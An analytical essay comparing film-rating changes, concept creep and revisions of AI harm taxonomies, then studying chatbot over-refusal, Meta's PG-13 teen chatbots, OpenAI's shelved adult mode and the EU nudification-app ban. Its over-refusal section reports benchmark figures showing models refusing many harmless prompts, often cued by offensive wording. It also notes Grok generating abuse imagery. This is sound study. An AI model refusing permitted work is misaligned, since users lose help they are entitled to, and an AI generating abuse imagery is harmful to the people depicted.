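Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson (2018), in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG 13 Movies*, found that parents were more willing to let children watch gun violence if it seemed justified, but still thought such films more appropriate for children older than 13. Their answers don't necessarily imply support for an R rating, which restricts admission for viewers under 17, since parents might have had 14 or 15 in mind. But the finding doesn't support Valenti's defence that parents had relaxed as fast as the films had changed.

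### Changes the BBFC announced

The BBFC changes its standards openly. For its 2024 guidelines, its researchers showed members of the public 33 full-length films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* sets out the resulting changes.

| Material | New treatment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly intense violence, at any rating | Stricter | People find some of it distressing or disturbing |
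| Sex scenes between 12A and 15 | Stricter | Concern about detail, nudity and length |
| Insults such as "bitch" | Stricter | Parents fear that children will repeat them |
| Cannabis at 12A | More lenient, unless detailed, glamorised or frequent | People mind it less than in 2019 |
| Solvent misuse | More lenient | People found the old policy too cautious, and experts agreed |
| Some sex references between 15 and 18 | More lenient | People accept them, especially in comedy |
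| Trailers | More lenient in most areas | People were comfortable with it |

All seven changes moved a threshold, some making it stricter and others looser, so "creep" is the wrong word. The changes on sex and violence were based on what people find disturbing. Drugs are different because a boy who copies a scene of solvent misuse may die, whatever the public thinks of the scene. The board did have expert advice on solvents, but for cannabis it mentions only that audiences have become more relaxed. That is a good enough reason to relax the old rule if it was meant to prevent offence, but not if it was meant to stop teenagers from copying the scenes.

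ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* (2024) reports that the early Bond films *Goldfinger* and *From Russia With Love* could go from PG to 12A under new rules. A British film keeps its old rating until a distributor resubmits it, so films with the same rating may have passed under standards sixty years apart.

When *Mary Poppins* came back in February 2024 for its sixtieth anniversary, the board raised its rating from U (suitable for all) to PG. The new Guidelines had not yet taken effect, so the existing ones applied. The BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024) explains that Admiral Boom, an old man who thinks he commands a ship, twice uses the word "hottentots", a derogatory colonial name for a people of southern Africa. He asks a child whether he is off to defeat some, and later shouts that they are attacking when he sees chimney sweeps with sooty faces.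 Under the Guidelines, discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U "unless clearly disapproved of", and nobody in the film disapproves of the word.

The BBFC's threshold had plainly moved between 2013 and 2024. *Mary Poppins*, the board's record of the film's ratings, describes the same word in almost the same terms in its entries for both years, but the board's 2013 summary was that the film contained no material likely to offend or harm. The 2013 raters had noticed the word, so the rating can't have changed because they missed it.

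Screen Daily reports that the decision drew 56 of the 224 ratings complaints the board received in 2024. The board defended it by saying that very young viewers might repeat the word "without realising the potential for offence". This concern resembles the board's usual worry about children copying dangerous behaviour, except that here they would copy offensive speech. A child could still wrong a classmate by using the word to them, but a parent can prevent that by explaining the word, and a PG is a suitable prompt to do so.

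The same year, the board defended the 12A for *Dune: Part Two* after complaints about the film's knives. It argued that these weapons are fantastical, unlike those "that children may have access to". The American board also makes allowances for fantasy, but its reason is that fantasy looks less real. The British reason is more closely tied to actual danger because it concerns what a child could get hold of.

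The British film rating board has lowered some ratings on review. In July 2020, The Press and Journal reported that the board had lowered the rating of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, a comedy many people once considered blasphemous.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that his field's concepts of harm had spread in two directions, a change he called "concept creep". Horizontal creep widens a concept's scope to new kinds of case, and vertical creep lowers its threshold to include milder ones. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, illustrate both with bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for repeated, deliberate aggression by one child against a weaker one. The concept crept horizontally when they began to apply it to offices and social media, and vertically when they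 stopped requiring the behaviour to be repeated.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study that tested this on about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. The words "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more common, and some also broadened in meaning. Psychologists came to use "addiction" less for substances and more for behaviour such as gaming.

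Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, explain one way to measure breadth. They take up to 50 sentences containing a word from each five-year period, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Then

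breadth = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of sentences.

They repeat the sampling ten times and average the results. If sentences about trauma had an average similarity of 0.6 in one period and 0.5 in a later one, the breadth of "trauma" would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5. A word's breadth can rise because people apply it to more things, or because they discuss the same thing in more settings. For example, if hospital accountants start to write about the cost of treating trauma, breadth may rise even though nobody has changed what counts as trauma.

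The evidence that thresholds have fallen is weaker. Xiao and colleagues measured the severity of the five words on either side of "anxiety" or "depression", using existing ratings of how unpleasant and how agitating people found thousands of English words. Adding the two ratings gives each word a score from 2 to 18. The words around both terms became more severe, in psychology abstracts and in general American texts. Xiao and colleagues had expected them to become milder, as an earlier study had found for the words around "trauma" from the 1970s onwards. In the abstracts, time accounted for 73% of the variation in the score for "anxiety" and 15% for "depression".

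Both words seem to have moved into more clinical contexts. In the 1970s, the word that most often appeared near "anxiety" in the abstracts was "test", as in exam nerves. By the 1990s, "test" had dropped out of the top ten, and "disorder" and "symptom", which score 10.1 and 9.8 against an average of 7.9, had entered it. This is evidence against vertical creep only if more severe neighbouring words mean more severe cases. If doctors started to diagnose ordinary exam nerves as an "anxiety disorder", the score would rise even though they had lowered the threshold for diagnosis.

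Baes and colleagues proposed a second measure that partly avoids this problem. They count how often writers put an adjective such as "severe" or "serious" in front of "mental illness", reasoning that if people need the adjective more often, the phrase alone has come to suggest something milder.

Concept creep may have happened because many kinds of harm have declined. In Levari's experiments, people widened a category as clear cases became rare. People may also have grown more sensitive to harm, and some campaigners stretch words on purpose. These text studies can't show how much each cause contributed.

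### Versions of AI taxonomies

AI developers revise their lists much more often than film boards do, and for more varied reasons. The table compares earlier and later versions of three of the developers' lists.

| Taxonomy | Earlier version | Later version | Added | Reorganised or narrowed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2022: 5 main categories | 2024: 6 | 1 | None | None |
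| Meta's Llama Guard | 2023: 6 categories | 2025: 14 | 6 new subjects | 4 old categories became 6 | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2023: 4 tracked risks | 2025: 3 | None | 2 | 1 |

OpenAI probably added "illicit" to its filter because more developers were using the filter on chatbots. More companies had products in 2024 than in 2022 that might explain how to shoplift, though shoplifting itself had not become more harmful.

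Llama Guard's first version put violence and hate in one category and had others for guns, drugs and criminal planning. Meta later adopted the 12 categories of the MLCommons benchmark, an industry standard, and added two of its own, on elections and on the abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. The code interpreter category followed a new capability, as did Microsoft's addition of task adherence, which only makes sense for agents. The elections category appeared in July 2024, a few months before an American presidential election, which suggests that Meta was responding to public concern. Most of the other changes came from adopting the MLCommons standard, including the addition of defamation, privacy and copyright, which were covered by law long before chatbots existed.

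Meta also made its list more precise by splitting violence from hate. The split added a category, but the filter may flag no more text than before, so the number of categories is a poor measure of how much a taxonomy prohibits.

OpenAI, by contrast, narrowed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework had tracked four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion, limited autonomy to AI self-improvement, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second list for risks that needed more research. It now wanted to track only risks that were, among other things, measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. It left persuasion to its rules on use and on model behaviour. This changed who was responsible for the risk, but doesn't imply that OpenAI's models had become less persuasive.

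The same revision cut the scale for each risk from four levels to two, "high" and "critical". A model that would have scored "medium" in 2023 now has no label, but this made little practical difference because the old rules already allowed OpenAI to release "medium" models. Another new clause could matter more. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, even though its model would be just as dangerous as before. OpenAI promised to say so publicly if it does this, and to check first that it would not meaningfully add to the risk.

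None of these changes clearly followed new evidence that somebody had been injured. That isn't always a fault, since a developer shouldn't have to wait for the first victim of a biological weapon. But it means that a change in the length of the list doesn't show whether AI has become more or less harmful.

Software developers can separate changes in their rules from changes in the material being rated. This is hard to do with films because the raters of 1992 are no longer available. Suppose a filter flagged 200 of 10,000 messages in 2024, and its replacement flags 300 of 10,000 in 2026. The developer can run the new filter on the 2024 messages. If it flags 260 of them, the new filter accounts for 60 of the 100 extra flags, and the other 40 come from changes in what people write.

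### When a category should widen

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common views of society's growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the left, is that people have started to notice suffering they used to tolerate. The other, often associated with the right, is that people have become fragile. Each view can be true in some cases, so it helps to ask what a particular change was for.

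A category that measures offence can change with public opinion, as the BBFC's treatment of "bitch" did, provided people have a good reason to be offended. Public opinion alone isn't enough, because Hollywood's old ban on interracial couples reflected it too.

A category that measures danger should be widened only to cover a new kind of victim or a new way of causing injury. Sexual deepfakes qualify because they injure people who never posed for a sexual picture, and a list written before anyone could make a convincing fake from a few photographs had no reason to mention them. A developer could also reasonably lower the threshold for restricting instructions if AI systems became able to supply the step that used to stop most amateurs, because more readers could then act on the same text.

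Even when there is good reason to extend a category, the new cases may belong in a category of their own. Harassment by a manager can be as bad as bullying in a playground, but a headteacher can't do anything about it. Grouping the two therefore makes more sense for a researcher who studies cruelty than for someone who has to decide how to respond.

Widening a category can also lead people to take its original cases less seriously. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that a broader concept of trauma leads people to judge trauma less serious. Something similar can happen to content moderators. Suppose a filter flags 100 messages a day, 50 of them serious, and a moderator reads each one with care. If a wider definition adds 400 messages, five of them serious, the share of serious messages falls from 50% to 11%. The filter has caught five more serious messages, but the moderator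 may now read less carefully and miss more than five of the original 50.

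## What happens when AI systems act on the categories

When a harmless request is wrongly labeled harmful, a human moderator who checks the label before anything happens loses a little time, but if a chatbot acts on the label by itself, the user doesn't get an answer. Researchers measure this over-refusal by writing requests that sound unsafe but aren't, and counting how many a chatbot refuses.

### Requests that only sound dangerous

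An early test, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 safe one-sentence questions in ten groups. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person". The unsafe questions are necessary because a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Later tests are larger or harder. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of 1,319 that seem toxic but are harmless and a contrasting set of 655 that are toxic. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compares 340 safe prompts with 240 unsafe ones. It also includes conversations of several turns, to test whether a chatbot takes the harmless context into account.

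*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports how six commercial models responded in August 2026 to 7,664 prompts each from ten public tests. The table shows how often they refused prompts in three harmless sets and one harmful set. The figures for Claude Opus 5 include prompts that a separate filter stopped. The figures for the other models leave out such prompts, of which there were few or none.

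| Share refused | XSTest (safe questions) | OR-Bench (hard set) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

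These models have almost stopped refusing XSTest's safe questions, perhaps partly because developers have had three years to train on similar ones. They still refuse many prompts from the newer sets. These tests use prompts that were chosen as likely to provoke a refusal, so the results don't imply that models refuse one in four messages from ordinary users.

One model can refuse fewer harmless requests than another and still stop as many harmful ones. Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini stopped the same share of the HarmBench prompts, but Opus 5 refused 29% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, while GPT-5 mini refused 37%.

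About half of Opus 5's refusals came from the filter, which can stop a prompt before the model writes anything. Based on Jordan's counts, the filter stopped about 9% of all prompts labelled harmless and 22% of those labelled harmful. Anthropic may have built it for only a few kinds of danger, which would explain why it left most of the harmful prompts to the model.

Jordan reports results by test, not by harm category. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares refusals across categories for four models answering risky questions in Chinese. MiniMax-M2.5 tended to refuse in every category, while DeepSeek-V3.2 refused less. But a refusal is often a reasonable answer to a risky question, so these figures don't measure over-refusal. The study also detected refusals by keyword, which can mislead. When Jordan checked replies for phrases that typically open a refusal, GPT-5 mini seemed to refuse 32.8%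 of all prompts. Judges who read the whole replies put the rate at 20.9%, because the model often began with such a phrase and then answered.

### Offensive words and usable answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each word in a prompt contributes to a refusal. They made two versions of a set of prompts, one with added alarming words such as "bomb" and one with added neutral words such as "garden", and gave both to eight open models of at most 27 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its internal states just before it replied to the two versions, which gave them a direction associated with refusal. They then added each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and recorded how far it moved the internal state of one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, in that direction.

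Sexual terms and slurs ranked highest, along with words for rape, child abuse and violent crime. Words such as "bomb", "gun" and "hack" ranked lower, though still in the upper part of the list. Of the 24 alarming words used to find the direction, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" had the weakest effect on refusals. So this model seems to have responded more strongly to offensive words than to weapon words, although some of the top words name serious crimes.

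Adding the ten highest-scoring words from a second ranking to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised refusals by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. But the model usually treated the extra word as part of the request, and it isn't obvious what a user wants when they end a cooking question with a slur. Replacing a word is a fairer test. In harmless prompts a model had refused, swapping one influential word for a synonym cut refusals by between 3 and 28 points across the eight models, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Other AI models judged whether the synonyms kept the meaning, and no person checked them. The same dependence on wording can let a politely worded dangerous request through.

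*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on older and smaller models. A harmful training example also contains harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse that too. Suppose a developer labels "How do I open a safe without the owner noticing?" as theft. A model trained to refuse it may become more likely to refuse any question that starts with "How do I open a safe", including one from a locksmith's customer. The study found that the harmless questions a model refused were closer to this kind of wording in the model's internal states than the ones it answered.

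Jordan's results suggest that something besides wording matters in larger commercial models. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused only some of the time, all asking for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. After each was rewritten as a request to explain the same topic, the models stopped refusing 263 of them. Jordan would have expected them to stop refusing only about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference.

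The subject alone can't have caused those refusals, because it stayed the same. The models were responding to a difference like the one between describing an act and giving instructions for it. That difference is a better guide to danger than an unpleasant word, but still a rough one, since the original requests came from collections labelled harmless or merely controversial.

Neither study shows whether, overall, models refuse harmless requests more often for sounding offensive or for sounding dangerous. The studies used different models, and neither compared equal numbers of the two kinds of request. A developer could easily run that comparison. If its chatbot refused to explain the history of a slur more often than it refused to explain how dynamite works, the developer would have reason to suspect that safety training had taught the chatbot to avoid embarrassment.

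### Meta's PG-13 chatbots

Meta's plan to use the PG-13 rating for teenagers on Instagram also covered its chatbots. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *Meta's 'PG-13' teen accounts not guided by movie ratings*, report that Meta had changed the chatbots to be "guided by PG-13 ratings by default". The update was due that year in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. According to TribLive, teenagers were meant to see only the kind of content allowed in films like *Barbie* or *Superman*.

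The Motion Picture Association objected on the day of the announcement, 14 October 2025, and later signalled that it might sue. Ortutay reports that the association called the comparison misleading and said it could erode trust in film ratings. Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13* adds that the association thought Meta's description of the accounts didn't match the association's own guidelines. In December Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Under the March 2026 settlement, Meta's disclaimer also has to say that the association isn't rating anything on Instagram.

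Meta gave up most of the label but kept the rules behind it. In a statement that the Motion Picture Association published with the settlement, Meta said that it had reviewed its policies against the film criteria and would still apply those policies to teenagers by default. The announcement doesn't mention the chatbots. Since the dispute was about a trademark, it left open whether parents' judgments of whole films can be used to decide what a chatbot should say.

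One difficulty is deciding what counts as the whole work for a chatbot. A PG-13 film normally contains at most one use of the harshest swear words. A teenager may talk to a chatbot for months, so a limit of one per message would allow hundreds, while a limit of one per user would be far too strict. Even if only one reply in 1,000 contained something most parents would reject, a teenager who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

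Chatbots also differ from films in that they talk directly to the user. The line "I can't live without you" is fine when one character says it to another in a PG-13 romance, but a chatbot that says it to a lonely fifteen-year-old may make him feel responsible for the chatbot. A chatbot could also give a girl a starvation diet without any swearing, nudity or violence, which the film criteria weren't written to catch.

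They could still help with the content they were written for. Meta could show parents complete conversations between its chatbots and invented teenagers, and ask whether they would let their own child have them. This would be closer to what the film board does than applying its criteria to separate messages. It would also show how often the chatbots' language or sexual content went further than most parents wanted. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to check the diets.

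### OpenAI's plan for adults

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. He described this as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The feature was due in December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of worries about mental health, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems.

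The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected. The company's public explanation was milder. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said that other work was a higher priority for more users, and that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults.

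Other reports give three reasons for caution, and an age check addresses at most one of them. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok alarmed investors by generating child sexual abuse material, and that even after a fix, users could still make sexual images of people without their consent. Those images can harm the people in them whatever the user's age, but that harm is a weak reason to refuse written erotica about fictional adults.

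The second reason concerns users. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. An adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be worse off without being offended, and proving his age won't protect him.

The third reason was that OpenAI couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. Since January 2026 it had been introducing software that predicts users' ages, but Axios puts the error rate at more than 10%. That figure doesn't distinguish between children mistaken for adults, who get the erotica, and adults mistaken for children, who get an unnecessary refusal.

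Suppose that 900 adults and 100 children ask for erotica, and that the software misjudges the age of 10% of each group. It turns away 90 adults and admits ten children. OpenAI could admit fewer children by treating every uncertain case as a child, but it would then turn away more adults. Letting rejected adults show an identity document would fix most of the wrong refusals, but 90 people would have to show one, and the ten children would still get in. To keep those children out, OpenAI would have to ask everyone for a document. All 900 adults would then have to hand one over or go without, and some children would borrow a parent's.

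A cinema cashier can check a customer's age by looking at their face or driving licence, and keep no record of either. An online service that stores identity documents alongside users' chats has a list of named people and their sexual interests. If the list leaked, someone could lose a job or a marriage, so a measure that protects people from unsuitable content can create a new danger. The service can reduce that danger by having another company check the document and pass on only the answer "over 18", or by deleting the document after the check, but users have to trust it to do so.

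An age restriction therefore makes most sense when a few mistakes don't matter much. A teenager who hears swearing because the software misjudged his age has probably already heard it at school. Sexual conversations with a chatbot are a harder case, because nobody yet knows how they affect children, and a service that wrongly admitted one child in ten would expose many of them.

### The European ban on nudification apps

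"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image. The European Union banned these apps instead of restricting them to adults, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

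A company breaks the law by offering a system meant for this purpose. It also breaks the law if people can predictably and repeatedly use its system this way, without major technical changes, and it hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop them. The second rule can apply to general image generators even if their makers never advertised the feature. A company that deploys someone else's system breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such material.

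The test depends on the person shown, not on the viewer. If a man makes a convincing sexual fake of a colleague, the ban can apply even if everyone who sees it enjoys it, but this part of the ban doesn't apply if the colleague has properly consented, however many people the picture disgusts. Nor does it cover cartoonish pictures, nudes of imaginary adults, or changes to the background of an existing intimate picture, though all of these might offend people. The legislators cited the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, and the lasting psychological harm such images can cause.

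A filter can't detect from a picture whether the people in it consented. The regulation partly solves this by requiring companies whose systems are intended to make sexual images of real people to include a way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The same law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The regulation's reasons extend to wholly synthetic material, which may show no real child, on the ground that it risks making sexual violence against children seem normal. That harm doesn't depend on viewers being offended either, but it does depend on how the material affects them. The argument against faking a picture of a real woman doesn't depend on its effect on viewers, because the fake harms the woman herself.

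The victims are mostly women. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, a member who helped steer the law through, as saying that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it on the sites. Some of the evidence behind that total is weak, such as old search results for pages that may never have contained a picture. The study found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women.

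For 22 members, they also found pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain nothing obscene, so a filter for offensive content would probably let it through, even though the page gives visitors both the photograph and the means to abuse it.

The ban has had little visible effect so far, though it is only a few days old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable from the EU on the afternoon the ban began to apply. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law.

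National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines may not deter an anonymous operator outside Europe, so the authorities also need to reach the businesses through which people find the apps. The European Commission said in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services.

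### Choosing a response

A developer that has worked out what kind of injury it is worried about has several possible responses besides refusing.

| Response | When it suits offence | When it suits danger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The user may not expect the material | The user is the one at risk and would take care | Users stop reading warnings if there are too many |
| Restrict by age | Most adults accept it and most parents don't | Children are more likely to be hurt or to copy it | Wrong guesses about age, and loss of privacy |
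| Answer in part | The user wants the substance without the unpleasant detail | The developer can leave out the dangerous step | The missing detail may be what an honest user needed |
| Refuse | The user is directing abuse at someone else | Other people would be injured and no safe part would help | Over-refusal |

A warning can protect people from some dangers as well as spare them offence. Someone who asks which cleaning products to use together needs to know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, and has every reason to listen. But warning a poisoner that poisoning people is illegal doesn't help, because they already know.

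Age restrictions have a similar limit. They suit a stunt that a twelve-year-old might copy and an adult wouldn't, but not instructions for a biological weapon, which an adult could also use to kill people. Restricting a nudification app to verified adults would likewise protect hardly any of the women it is used against. The Williams Committee's division between restricting what offends and prohibiting what harms fits these cases, if harm includes injury to the people shown.

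Refusal is seldom the right response to offence alone, unless the users are children. Even when a request might be dangerous, a partial answer is often better than a refusal. A chatbot can explain why a safe resists drilling and how to find a qualified locksmith, without saying where to drill a particular model. Jordan's rewritten requests suggest that current AI models will usually give an explanation when someone asks for one. They could offer explanations more often when they decline to give instructions. The developer still has to check that the explanation leaves out the crucial step.

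Researchers disagree on how to count such answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale. A direct answer scores 1, and a reply that refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation scores 5. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative scores 2. Jordan's judges counted an offer to do a different task as a refusal. If a user asks for a fake review and gets marketing advice instead, the reply would score 2 on the paper's scale, but Jordan's judges would count it as a refusal.

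The choice of measure matters most when developers use it for training. If they penalise every reply that Jordan's judges would call a refusal, the chatbot gains nothing by offering the marketing advice. If they reward every reply that scores a 2, the chatbot earns as much for vague hedging as for a useful alternative. A better measure would record separately whether the user got something useful and whether the reply left out the part that could hurt someone.
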